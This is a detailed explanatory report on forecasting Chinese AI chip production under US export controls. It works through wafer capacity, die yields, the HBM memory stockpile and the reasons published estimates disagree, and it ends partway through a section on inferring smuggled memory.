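# Forecasting Chinese semiconductor and AI hardware progress under export controls

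## What is being forecast and under which restrictions

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, which train and run AI models, and of the machines that make them. China is building its own industry in response. Governments, investors and AI developers want to know how many AI chips Chinese firms will make and how good those chips will be, so many people now publish forecasts. The forecasts disagree, often by a factor of several.

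The US government alone has produced two forecasts of AI chip production by Huawei, China's leading designer of such chips, that are hard to reconcile. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025). Six months later, as the White House weighed whether to let the American chip designer Nvidia sell more to China, officials reportedly concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware took that wording from a Bloomberg report.

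Chip factories take years to build, so a jump of ten times or more in one year needs explaining. Part of the explanation may be motive, since the larger number helped to justify a sale. But two honest forecasters can also produce very different numbers because they count different things or expect different rules.

### How an AI chip is made

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, points out that "chip" is used loosely for both a single piece of silicon, called a die, and the complete packaged device. The packaged device contains one or more processor dies plus memory. Huawei's 910C has two processor dies, so anyone who mistakes a count of dies for a count of finished devices doubles their estimate of 910C output.

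Production starts with a design. Huawei and Beijing-based Cambricon are the best-known Chinese designers of AI chips. Their engineers use specialised software to turn a circuit into manufacturing instructions, which they send to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. In China, the foundry is usually SMIC.

SMIC prints the circuits onto wafers, thin discs of silicon. Analysts measure a factory's size by the number of wafers it starts each month and its technology by process node. Nodes are generations named in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean denser transistors. The best printing machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and China cannot buy them. SMIC therefore uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and builds up fine patterns over several exposures. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think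 tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), compares this to overlaying several coarse stencils to get one detailed image. SMIC reached 7 nm this way in 2022, further than experts had thought possible. Denser nodes require more and more exposures, which slows production and raises costs.

The foundry's wafer is then cut into dies, and the share of dies that work is the yield. Defects fall roughly evenly across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in its successor, the Ascend 950.

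A processor also needs memory close by, or it sits idle waiting for data. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate HBM. China's main hope is CXMT, its largest memory maker. CXMT began 2026 with very little HBM output but plenty of LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of memory. Epoch AI infers that this is why Huawei built one version of the Ascend 950 around memory similar to LPDDR. That version has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C.

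Packaging joins the processor dies and HBM stacks on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring that carries data between them. China is generally strong in assembly, testing and packaging, according to *Semiconductors*, an overview by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. AI chips are still a hard case because a failed package wastes good dies and scarce memory, and the loss grows with the size of the package.

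The last step is wiring the finished chips into a system. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable rack links 72. Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them, and Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei competes best.

Because a finished chip needs all of these inputs, the scarcest one limits output. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, makes this point about American supply, and it holds equally for China. Suppose a company has enough working dies for 1 million chips, packaging capacity for 600,000 and memory for 400,000. It can finish only 400,000 chips, and doubling its die output would add none. A forecaster who looks only at SMIC's wafers would miss the memory limit.

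The inputs can also come from outside China. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC, the leading chip foundry, and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled both. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 Ascend units for 2025, four times Kessler's ceiling, and much of the stockpile went into them. Estimates of how many chips Huawei can make are therefore much lower if they exclude the stockpile, which will run out.

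### The controls

The restrictions began in 2019, when the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which meant American firms needed a licence to supply it. By MERICS's count, 33 of Huawei's 92 core suppliers were American at the time. In May 2020 Washington extended the restrictions to foreign firms that use American technology to supply Huawei. As a result, Huawei lost access to TSMC, at least officially, and turned to SMIC.

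In October 2022 the controls expanded from one company to all buyers in China, and covered advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just below the performance limits. In October 2023, BIS lowered the limits to cover those chips and extended the rules to overseas companies with headquarters in China, as Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* recounts. The revision also tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment.

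Chinese companies could still buy HBM until the BIS rule of December 2024 restricted sales of the memory itself. This may be the most important date for forecasting, because Huawei could no longer buy HBM from Samsung and was left with its stockpile, what it could smuggle and what CXMT could learn to make.

Policy on finished chips then tightened briefly before loosening. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the limits, but it reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a considerably stronger chip from 2024. BIS put this into a rule in January 2026. It now reviews licence applications for chips up to the level of the H200 and its AMD rival, the MI325X, case by case instead of presuming refusal.

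Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the rule's conditions. A seller may ship to China no more than half the volume it ships to American customers for domestic use, and its sales to China may not reduce supply in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and a 25 percent tariff applies to those that pass through the United States. IFP estimated that the rule could allow up to about one million chips, which would have roughly four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself in 2026.

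### Where things stand in December 2026

Very little of that million has reached mainland China. Licences came quickly: the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. Deliveries did not follow. In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "very few shipments" relative to the licences, as FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) reported. (FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues for tighter controls.)

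Much of the obstruction was on the Chinese side. Beijing wants its technology companies to buy domestic chips, and it set up its own import approvals. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the first H200s under that system went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

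Nvidia has since stopped shipping chips to China under the January rule, which still stands, though the halt may be temporary. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, it sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That equals fewer than 90,000 H200s at $27,000 each, which IFP gives as the reported Chinese price. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping these products to China. Kress did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips never had approval. Jensen Huang, back as chief executive after a brief ouster, told lawmakers on 1 December that Nvidia should be able to compete in China within security limits, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued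 chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

In the same week, Washington also restricted Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia, which they had been renting legally. A BIS rule in force since 19 November requires data centres to have a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. The rule also makes it harder for foundries and packaging companies to accept advanced designs from firms that BIS has not approved, which directly affects Chinese designers who hope to manufacture abroad. Data centres that already serve Chinese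 clients have until February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

IFP estimated in October that rented overseas chips supplied 24 percent of China's AI computing power and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22 percent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. If that is roughly right, nearly half of the computing power Chinese firms used came from neither Chinese factories nor licensed imports. The controls are likely to change further. At the end of November, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would tighten them if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Tao (2026), *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

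Any forecast of China's computing power is therefore partly a forecast of American and Chinese policy. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December, projects that strict enforcement and an end to H200 licences would raise the American lead in computing power in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A headline about China "catching up" could refer to any of four things.

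One thing being forecast is the level of technology, which people usually express as a lag in years. The lag can refer to a manufacturing process or a finished chip. MERICS compares processes and puts SMIC about five years behind TSMC, because TSMC had a 7 nm process in 2018. Epoch AI compares chips and puts Huawei about four years behind, because the strongest version of its Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. The distinction matters because a designer can improve a chip by putting more silicon in each package, without any improvement in the process.

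Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 are 1.5 million chips from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia, about four times as many.

Total computing power combines the two. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, the power of one Nvidia H100. To get it, an analyst takes each type of chip, divides its published peak processing power by that of the H100, multiplies by the number of chips made and adds up the results:

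total = Σ (number of chips of type *i*) × (peak power of type *i* ÷ peak power of an H100)

On this measure, the 1.5 million Huawei chips in Epoch AI's figures are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or about 0.6 each. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million, or about 3.9 each. Huawei's total is therefore about a quarter of Nvidia's in chips but less than 4 percent in computing power. Even that probably overstates Huawei's position, because peak speeds don't account for memory or software, and Nvidia's software is more mature.

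Totals also differ in whether they count chips made in a year or chips already installed. CSIS projected an installed base of about 4.6 million AI processors in China at the end of 2025, more than half of them Nvidia models made for the Chinese market. CSIS argues that forecasts should focus on whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to keep up, rather than on national totals. CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, likewise warns that large numbers of weaker chips can add up to a world-class data centre. A country can build such a data centre even if its national total is far behind.

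The last quantity is the self-sufficiency ratio, the share of domestic demand that Chinese suppliers meet, which analysts usually measure in money. Export controls can raise this ratio even if Chinese production stays the same. Suppose Chinese buyers spend $50 billion on AI chips, $20 billion of it with Chinese suppliers, so the ratio is 40 percent. If controls then cut off $20 billion of foreign chips and nothing else changes, the ratio rises to 67 percent, though China has less computing power than before. The ratio can also fall while Chinese production grows, if demand grows faster. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that demand in China will grow fast enough to worsen the shortage despite rising domestic production.

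### Who makes the forecasts

Supply-chain researchers, such as Epoch AI and the firm SemiAnalysis, estimate the number of finished chips from factory capacity, yields and memory supply. Think tanks often use those estimates to work out how a given policy would change chip output, and many have a policy they favour. Investment banks focus on revenue and market share because their clients are deciding whether to buy shares in companies like SMIC and Cambricon. Officials tend to give a single figure with little explanation of their method, sometimes drawing on intelligence that outsiders can't check. Companies know their own plans best, but they also have the most to gain from how others see them. Huawei publishes a roadmap of future chips, while Nvidia has a reason to describe Huawei as a formidable rival when it asks for permission to sell. Outsiders in all these groups lack the same basic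 data, because China has good reason to obscure its factories' capacity and yields, and CSIS expects it to keep doing so.

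## Estimating how many processor dies China can make

Most forecasts of China's processor output come down to one multiplication:

working dies per year = wafers per month × 12 × share of wafers for AI chips × dies per wafer × yield

The investment bank Morgan Stanley's 2025 forecast is a good first example because it includes numbers for almost every term. According to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, the bank expected SMIC to process 7,000 wafers of AI chips a month that year. Each wafer fits 78 of Huawei's Ascend 910B dies, and the bank expected 30 percent of them to work. That gives 7,000 × 12 × 78 × 0.30, or about 2 million working dies. (The 7,000 wafers are all for AI chips, so there is no need to multiply by AI chips' share of production.) Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 2 million would be enough for 1 million 910Cs if none failed in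 packaging.

For 2027, the bank expected 18,000 wafers a month and a yield of 70 percent. The same calculation then gives 11.8 million dies, six times as many. The extra wafers alone would have multiplied output by only 2.6, so almost half of the growth comes from the assumption that SMIC will greatly improve its yield.

### Where the inputs come from

Analysts mostly infer wafer capacity from purchases of chipmaking tools and from factory construction. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), estimates that Huawei's spending on these tools rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making Huawei the world's fourth-largest buyer.

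Spending on tools is only a rough guide to chip output. Chinese firms order years' worth of tools before new controls take effect, so some machines may sit unused for a while. ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine that China can still buy, can make 7 nm chips, but factories also use it for older chips, so we can't tell from a sale which kind the buyer will make.

Company filings are less useful. SMIC's reported revenue of $4.46 billion for the first half of 2025 covers the whole company. TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%* (2025) repeated a claim in the newspaper Commercial Times that SMIC would double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, while Patel and colleagues expected growth of a third.

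The share of wafers that goes to AI chips is a business decision that SMIC and Huawei can change within months. Patel and colleagues think the share was fairly low in 2025 because phone processors are smaller and yield better, so they make more commercial sense. Huawei could make fewer phone chips without leaving China short of them, since TSMC can still make chips for Oppo and Xiaomi. Other AI chip designers want the same wafers. Cambricon aims to deliver about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than triple its 2025 output, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

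Dies per wafer is the one input that outsiders know well. A teardown, in which engineers take a chip apart and measure it, gives the area of the die. A standard approximation does the rest:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm, and *A* is the area of the die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a die of 665 mm², the result is 80, close to Morgan Stanley's 78.

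Yield figures come largely from leaks and are hard to reconcile. Trivium China's *Is Huawei about to defy US export controls yet again?* (2024) recounts that in November 2024 Reuters' sources put the yield at about 20 percent for the 910C and 50 percent for the 910B. The gap is odd because the 910C consists of two 910B dies.

The two numbers may measure different things. If half of all dies work, two dies picked at random will both work a quarter of the time. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that, according to CSIS's industry sources, about 75 percent of 910Cs survive packaging. Multiplying 25 percent by 75 percent gives 19 percent. The match could be a coincidence, since manufacturers usually test dies before packaging them, but anyone who uses a leaked yield needs to know whether it refers to a die or a finished chip.

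Yield estimates also depend on what counts as a working chip. CSIS put SMIC's 7 nm yield at about 20 percent for *fully functional* chips. But an AI processor has many identical cores, so its designer can switch off faulty ones and still sell the chip. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noticed that the second generation of Huawei's Ascend 910 has fewer AI cores than the first. It suggested that Huawei either had to switch some off because of poor yields or chose a smaller die to fit more on each of SMIC's scarce wafers.

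Errors in these inputs multiply. With 20,000 wafers a month, a 10 percent share for AI chips, 80 dies per wafer and a 20 percent yield, SMIC would make about 380,000 working dies a year. With 45,000 wafers, a 25 percent share and a 50 percent yield, it would make 5.4 million. The two shares are illustrative, but the wafer counts and yields come from published estimates or leaks. Forecasters using plausible inputs can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of 14.

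### Why Huawei shrank its dies

The simplest model of yield is:

yield = exp(−die area × defect density)

The Poisson yield formula assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random and that a single defect ruins a die. The average number of defects per die is then the die's area times the defect density, and the formula gives the chance that a die has none.

SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, so Epoch AI uses a hypothetical one. It assumes that 70 percent of the 137 mm² dies for Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies this density to the dies in the Ascend 910C and the Ascend 950.

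| | 665 mm² die (Ascend 910C) | 400 mm² die (Ascend 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Working silicon per wafer | 9,400 mm² | 20,200 mm² |
| Working dies per year from 10,000 wafers a month | 1.7 million | 6.1 million |
| Two-die chips per year, before packaging losses | 0.85 million | 3.0 million |

Huawei gets about 3.6 times as many working dies from each wafer by using the smaller design, but each die has 40 percent less area for circuits. The total circuit area on working dies is a fairer measure of the gain, and it roughly doubles.

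Using smaller dies helps less when the process has fewer defects. At 0.10 defects per square centimetre, the larger die would yield 51 percent and the smaller one 67 percent, and the smaller die would give only 1.4 times as much working silicon. Nvidia, which uses TSMC's far more mature factories, builds its Blackwell chips from two dies that are each about as large as lithography machines can print.

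Real yields won't follow the formula exactly. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without defects than the formula predicts, and Huawei can still use some flawed dies by switching off cores. A die can also fail because it runs too slowly or too hot, even when no single defect is the cause.

Still, the model is useful for judging forecasts of improvement. For a 665 mm² die, Morgan Stanley's forecast that yield will rise from 30 to 70 percent in two years would require SMIC to eliminate about 70 percent of its defects. Goldman Sachs expects much slower progress, with yields on SMIC's advanced processes reaching 23 percent in 2026, 50 percent in 2030 and 75 percent only in 2035, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*. The banks may have assumed different dies, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of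 most of a decade.

### The N+3 process

SMIC made the Ascend 910 series' dies on N+2, its second-generation 7 nm process, but makes the Ascend 950's on the newer N+3, so the two probably have different defect densities. The research firm TechInsights identified N+3 in December 2025 when it took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) places N+3 well short of the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung sell.

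*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for the same chip, measured in SemiAnalysis's laboratory. That is slightly more than the 107.7 million of N6, a late member of TSMC's 7 nm family. The chip's basic circuit cells are about 10 percent smaller in each direction than those of N+2, so SMIC can fit more circuitry on a die of the same size.

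N+3's density makes it harder to manufacture. Its finest wires repeat every 32.5 nm, too close together for a DUV machine to print directly or with one round of doubling. SMIC appears to use quadruple patterning. The machine prints a coarse set of lines, then engineers coat the sides of each line with a thin film and remove the original, which leaves two lines where there was one. Repeating the process turns those two lines into four. TSMC's N6 needs only one doubling for the equivalent wires. Each added step increases the risk of misalignment between layers.

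TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy expects "significant yield challenges" on N+3 for this reason, according to 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. Under the yield model, if N+3 has 66 percent more defects per unit of area than N+2, a 400 mm² die on N+3 would have about the same yield as a 665 mm² die on N+2. Each wafer would then produce about 25 working dies for the Ascend 950, half as many as in the table.

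### Eight months from wafer to chip

SMIC is also slower than TSMC. J.P. Morgan analysts estimate that it takes six months to process a wafer of AI chips and two more to package and assemble them, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. TSMC typically needs 90 to 100 days for a 7 nm wafer and another 30 to 60 for advanced packaging.

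Repeated exposures probably explain only part of why SMIC takes so long, since TSMC also made its first 7 nm chips on DUV machines and was faster. 3DTested suggests that SMIC may have too few of the better machines, or that its factory may be less efficient in general.

If chips take eight months to make, those that Huawei finishes in 2026 began as wafers between May 2025 and April 2026. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC's capacity grows from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026. Multiplying 60,000 by 12 would overestimate the year's output by at least a third, because average capacity during the months when those wafers were started was about 45,000 or less. This error is larger when capacity grows faster.

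### Do the capacity estimates really disagree?

Published figures for 2025 range from 7,000 to 45,000 wafers a month. Besides the two forecasts already described, Morgan Stanley produced a later series, which the website Index.vn summarised, and Goldman Sachs produced a model in August 2026. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei also published figures from unnamed sources, which are reported in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

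| Source | What it counts | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC's total capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
| Morgan Stanley, via Zafar | SMIC's wafers for AI chips only | 7,000 in 2025; 18,000 in 2027 |
| Morgan Stanley, via Index.vn | China's production at 12 nm and below | 8,000 in 2023; 20,000 in 2027; 42,000 in 2028; 50,000 in 2030 |
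| Goldman Sachs, via Observatorio Global UDLAP | China's supply at 7 nm and below | about 9,300 in 2025 (implied); 410,000 in 2035 |
| Nikkei, via TrendForce | China's output at the 7 nm and 5 nm level | under 20,000 in early 2026; target of 100,000 in one to two years |

The largest gap, between SemiAnalysis and the first Morgan Stanley forecast, exists mostly because they count different things. SemiAnalysis counts everything SMIC can make at 7 nm and below, including phone processors, while Morgan Stanley counts only wafers for AI chips. Dividing Morgan Stanley's figures by SemiAnalysis's gives an AI share of 16 percent in 2025 and 22 percent in 2027, which is reasonable because SemiAnalysis describes the share as low. SemiAnalysis's baseline scenario needs at most 20,000 wafers a month for Ascend dies.

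The two estimates of die production are also fairly close. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, which is about 2.5 million dies. Morgan Stanley's inputs imply 2 million.

Goldman's 2025 supply figure can be derived from its 2035 figure of 410,000 wafers. Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026) gives a growth rate of 46 percent a year, which multiplies supply by 44 over a decade and so implies about 9,300 wafers in 2025. A separate calculation from Goldman's demand figures gives roughly 10,000.

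That looks too low as a count of wafers started. Suppose Huawei sells 30 million phones a year with a processor the size of the Kirin 9020. A wafer holds about 460 such dies, so at a 70 percent yield Huawei would need nearly 8,000 wafers a month for phones alone. Adding Morgan Stanley's 7,000 wafers for AI chips brings the total to about 15,000.

The number makes more sense if Goldman adjusted supply for yield, so that a wafer on which a quarter of the dies work counts as a quarter of a wafer. At Goldman's 23 percent yield for 2026, 9,300 good wafers would require about 40,000 actual wafers, close to the SemiAnalysis estimate. *CXMT to Be Self-Sufficient for Half of DRAM Needs by 2028* (Kim, 2026) attributes the supply growth in Goldman's estimates to new capacity and better yields. Better yields raise the number of good dies but not the number of wafers started, which also suggests that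 Goldman adjusted for yield.

But the adjusted reading fits less well in 2035. With a 75 percent yield, an adjusted supply of 410,000 means nearly 550,000 actual wafers a month. Goldman expects SMIC to add monthly capacity of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers each year through 2031 and 20,000 each year after that, for a total of 260,000 to 380,000. Other Chinese factories would have to provide at least 125,000 more. They could, so the adjusted reading is likely but not certain.

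Morgan Stanley's later series has a similar ambiguity. Its 20,000 wafers for 2027 seem more likely to cover only AI chips than every Chinese chip at 12 nm and below, since the forecast is about AI processors. On that reading, the figure is consistent with the bank's earlier 18,000. If it covered every chip, the bank would be forecasting a quarter of what SemiAnalysis expects from SMIC alone, even though 12 nm is a looser limit.

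Nikkei's number is harder to explain. Its sources put current output at under 20,000 wafers a month, only weeks after the date for which Patel and colleagues estimated a capacity of 45,000. Timing accounts for part of the difference, because wafers finished in February 2026 were started around August 2025, when SMIC had fewer machines running. Some of the capacity may also have been idle. Even so, one of the two numbers is probably far off, and we can't tell which from the phone calculation above.

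J.P. Morgan's estimate of dies is also much lower than the others. It expected Chinese factories to supply Huawei with 600,000 to 650,000 large dies in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026. 3DTested treats these figures as roughly the number of finished processors. If J.P. Morgan meant two-die processors, the 2025 figure doubles to at most 1.3 million dies, which is still about half of what SemiAnalysis expected.

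Huawei planned for up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. A company plans around all its constraints, including memory, so this isn't necessarily the most SMIC could make.

The multiplication at the start of this section can also be used to check second-hand figures. According to 3DTested, SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei could get over 5 million dies in the last quarter of 2026 if SMIC gave half its output to Ascend, even with a yield below 50 percent. Half of 60,000 wafers a month for three months is 90,000 wafers, which hold about 7.2 million dies. For 5 million of them to work, SMIC would need a yield of about 70 percent. Either the capacity or the yield behind the forecast must be higher than the article suggests.

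Estimates for SMIC also leave out a growing part of the industry. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported on three factories intended to make Huawei's AI chips, the first due to start production by the end of that year and the others in 2026. At full production, the three could exceed SMIC's output on comparable lines, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025). Huawei denies that it plans to build its own factory, but Patel and colleagues believe that it owns and runs the three.

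China's second-largest foundry, Hua Hong, is also moving into 7 nm. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* puts its expected capacity at several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing both N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to. New factories usually start with poor yields, so Hua Hong's will probably increase China's wafer output proportionally more than its output of working dies at first.

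### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei's Ascend shipments in 2024 and 2025 can't be used to check these estimates, because Huawei also had a stockpile of dies made by TSMC. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers in 2024 through an intermediary, Sophgo, which hid the real customer from TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies this way. SMIC would have needed about a year and a half to make that many under Morgan Stanley's assumptions for 2025. CSIS made a lower estimate, that the stockpile would support up to 1 million 910Cs (about 2 million dies), of which roughly 750,000 would survive packaging.

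In October 2024, TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a processor made by TSMC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). A year later, it took apart multiple samples of the 910C and again found TSMC dies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC replied that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in 2024 and that it had since stopped making and selling such dies, according to Notebookcheck.

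These teardowns prove that Huawei used the stockpile, but they are weak evidence of SMIC's share. If half of all 910Cs contained SMIC dies and TechInsights opened three at random, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three had TSMC dies. The samples are also unlikely to be random, because the first chips to reach a laboratory tend to come from early production, when Huawei relied on the stockpile most.

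Shipments also don't show how many dies SMIC made. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain about 2 million dies. If a quarter of the dies were lost in packaging, Huawei would have used about 2.6 million, which is still less than it got from TSMC, so in principle it could have shipped all of those chips without any dies from SMIC. Patel and colleagues believe that SMIC made about 2.5 million dies in 2025 alone but that many of them had to wait for memory, which would also fit the shipments.

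The Ascend 950 should make SMIC's output easier to estimate, because its dies have a different design and Huawei can't substitute the ones it got from TSMC. Epoch AI's median forecast for 2026 includes about 1.07 million of these chips, which contain 2.1 million dies. If 80 percent of dies survive packaging, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascend chips, SMIC would have to make about 2.7 million. At 50 working dies per wafer, that takes about 4,400 wafers a month, well below even Morgan Stanley's figure of 7,000 for 2025. At 25 per wafer, it takes nearly 9,000 a month, and SMIC would have needed to start most of the wafers by April. Processor dies are therefore unlikely to limit Huawei as much as memory does in 2026, unless N+3's yields are very poor.

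## Estimating the supply of high-bandwidth memory

During 2025, many analysts came to see high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than processor dies, as the main limit on Chinese AI chip production. Patel and colleagues argued this in September 2025, estimating that Huawei could make 1.175 million Ascend chips that year, instead of 805,000, if it had enough HBM for its dies. They estimated that with unlimited HBM it could make more than 5 million in 2026.

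For dies and memory, the rule that the scarcest input limits output can be written as:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

A 910C takes two dies and eight stacks. When memory is the limit, another million stacks therefore allow 125,000 more chips, before packaging losses.

Beijing's requests in the 2025 trade talks also suggest that memory was the bottleneck. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM and did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines. They may have asked only for what they thought they could get, but the request fits the production estimates.

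### Counting the stockpile

BIS announced its HBM rule on 2 December 2024 but required full compliance only from 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. Other suppliers and routes bring their total for China's stockpile to 13 million, so more than half of it arrived after BIS announced the rule.

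Each stack holds 16 gigabytes (GB) and a 910C needs 128 GB, so each chip uses eight stacks. Dividing 13 million stacks by eight gives 1.6 million 910Cs, the figure Patel and colleagues use. This is an upper bound because it assumes that Huawei got every stack and lost none in packaging.

Epoch AI drops both assumptions and subtracts the memory that Huawei had already used by the end of 2025:

| Step | HBM stacks |
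|---|---|
| Foreign stacks acquired before the rule took effect | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share, assumed to be 80 percent | 10.4 million |
| In 300,000 finished 910Bs (four stacks each) and 610,000 finished 910Cs (eight each) | 6.1 million |
| Used in total, if 20 percent of packages fail | 7.6 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

After the same packaging losses, 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

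That remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest changes in the assumptions change it a lot. Huawei could make only 150,000 more 910Cs if it received 70 percent of the stacks, but 410,000 more if it received 90 percent. Lowering the assumed packaging yield from 80 percent to 75 percent, the figure CSIS heard from its industry sources, cuts the original estimate to 215,000.

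The date when the stockpile runs out is just as uncertain. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the last of it will go into chips in 2026. They disagree partly about how many chips had already used memory from the stockpile. Epoch AI subtracts only those made from late 2024 onwards, while Patel and colleagues' count of about 1.3 million covers all of 2024 and 2025. If all of those chips used stacks from the stockpile of 13 million, and every chip except the 910Cs from 2025 had four stacks, Huawei had used about 9.8 million stacks by the end of 2025, including losses. The rest of its 10.4 million stacks would be enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs.

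Huawei was still selling 910Cs in September 2026, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). The price of a 910C board had risen from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. The continued sales slightly favour the later date, though some of the boards may have come from inventory.

### Inferring smuggled memory from company revenues

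Epoch AI also counts memory that it thinks smugglers brought into China after the rule took effect. Nobody publishes figures for this, so it uses the monthly revenue reports of two distributors of Samsung memory. Some analysts suspect that sharp jumps in this revenue came from restricted HBM bound for China. Epoch AI treats all revenue above a normal baseline as sales of such HBM, converts it to gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 per GB, and assigns 80 percent of the result to Huawei.

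This gives enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025. If 20 percent is lost in packaging, that implies about 30 million GB in total, or $450 million of unexplained revenue.

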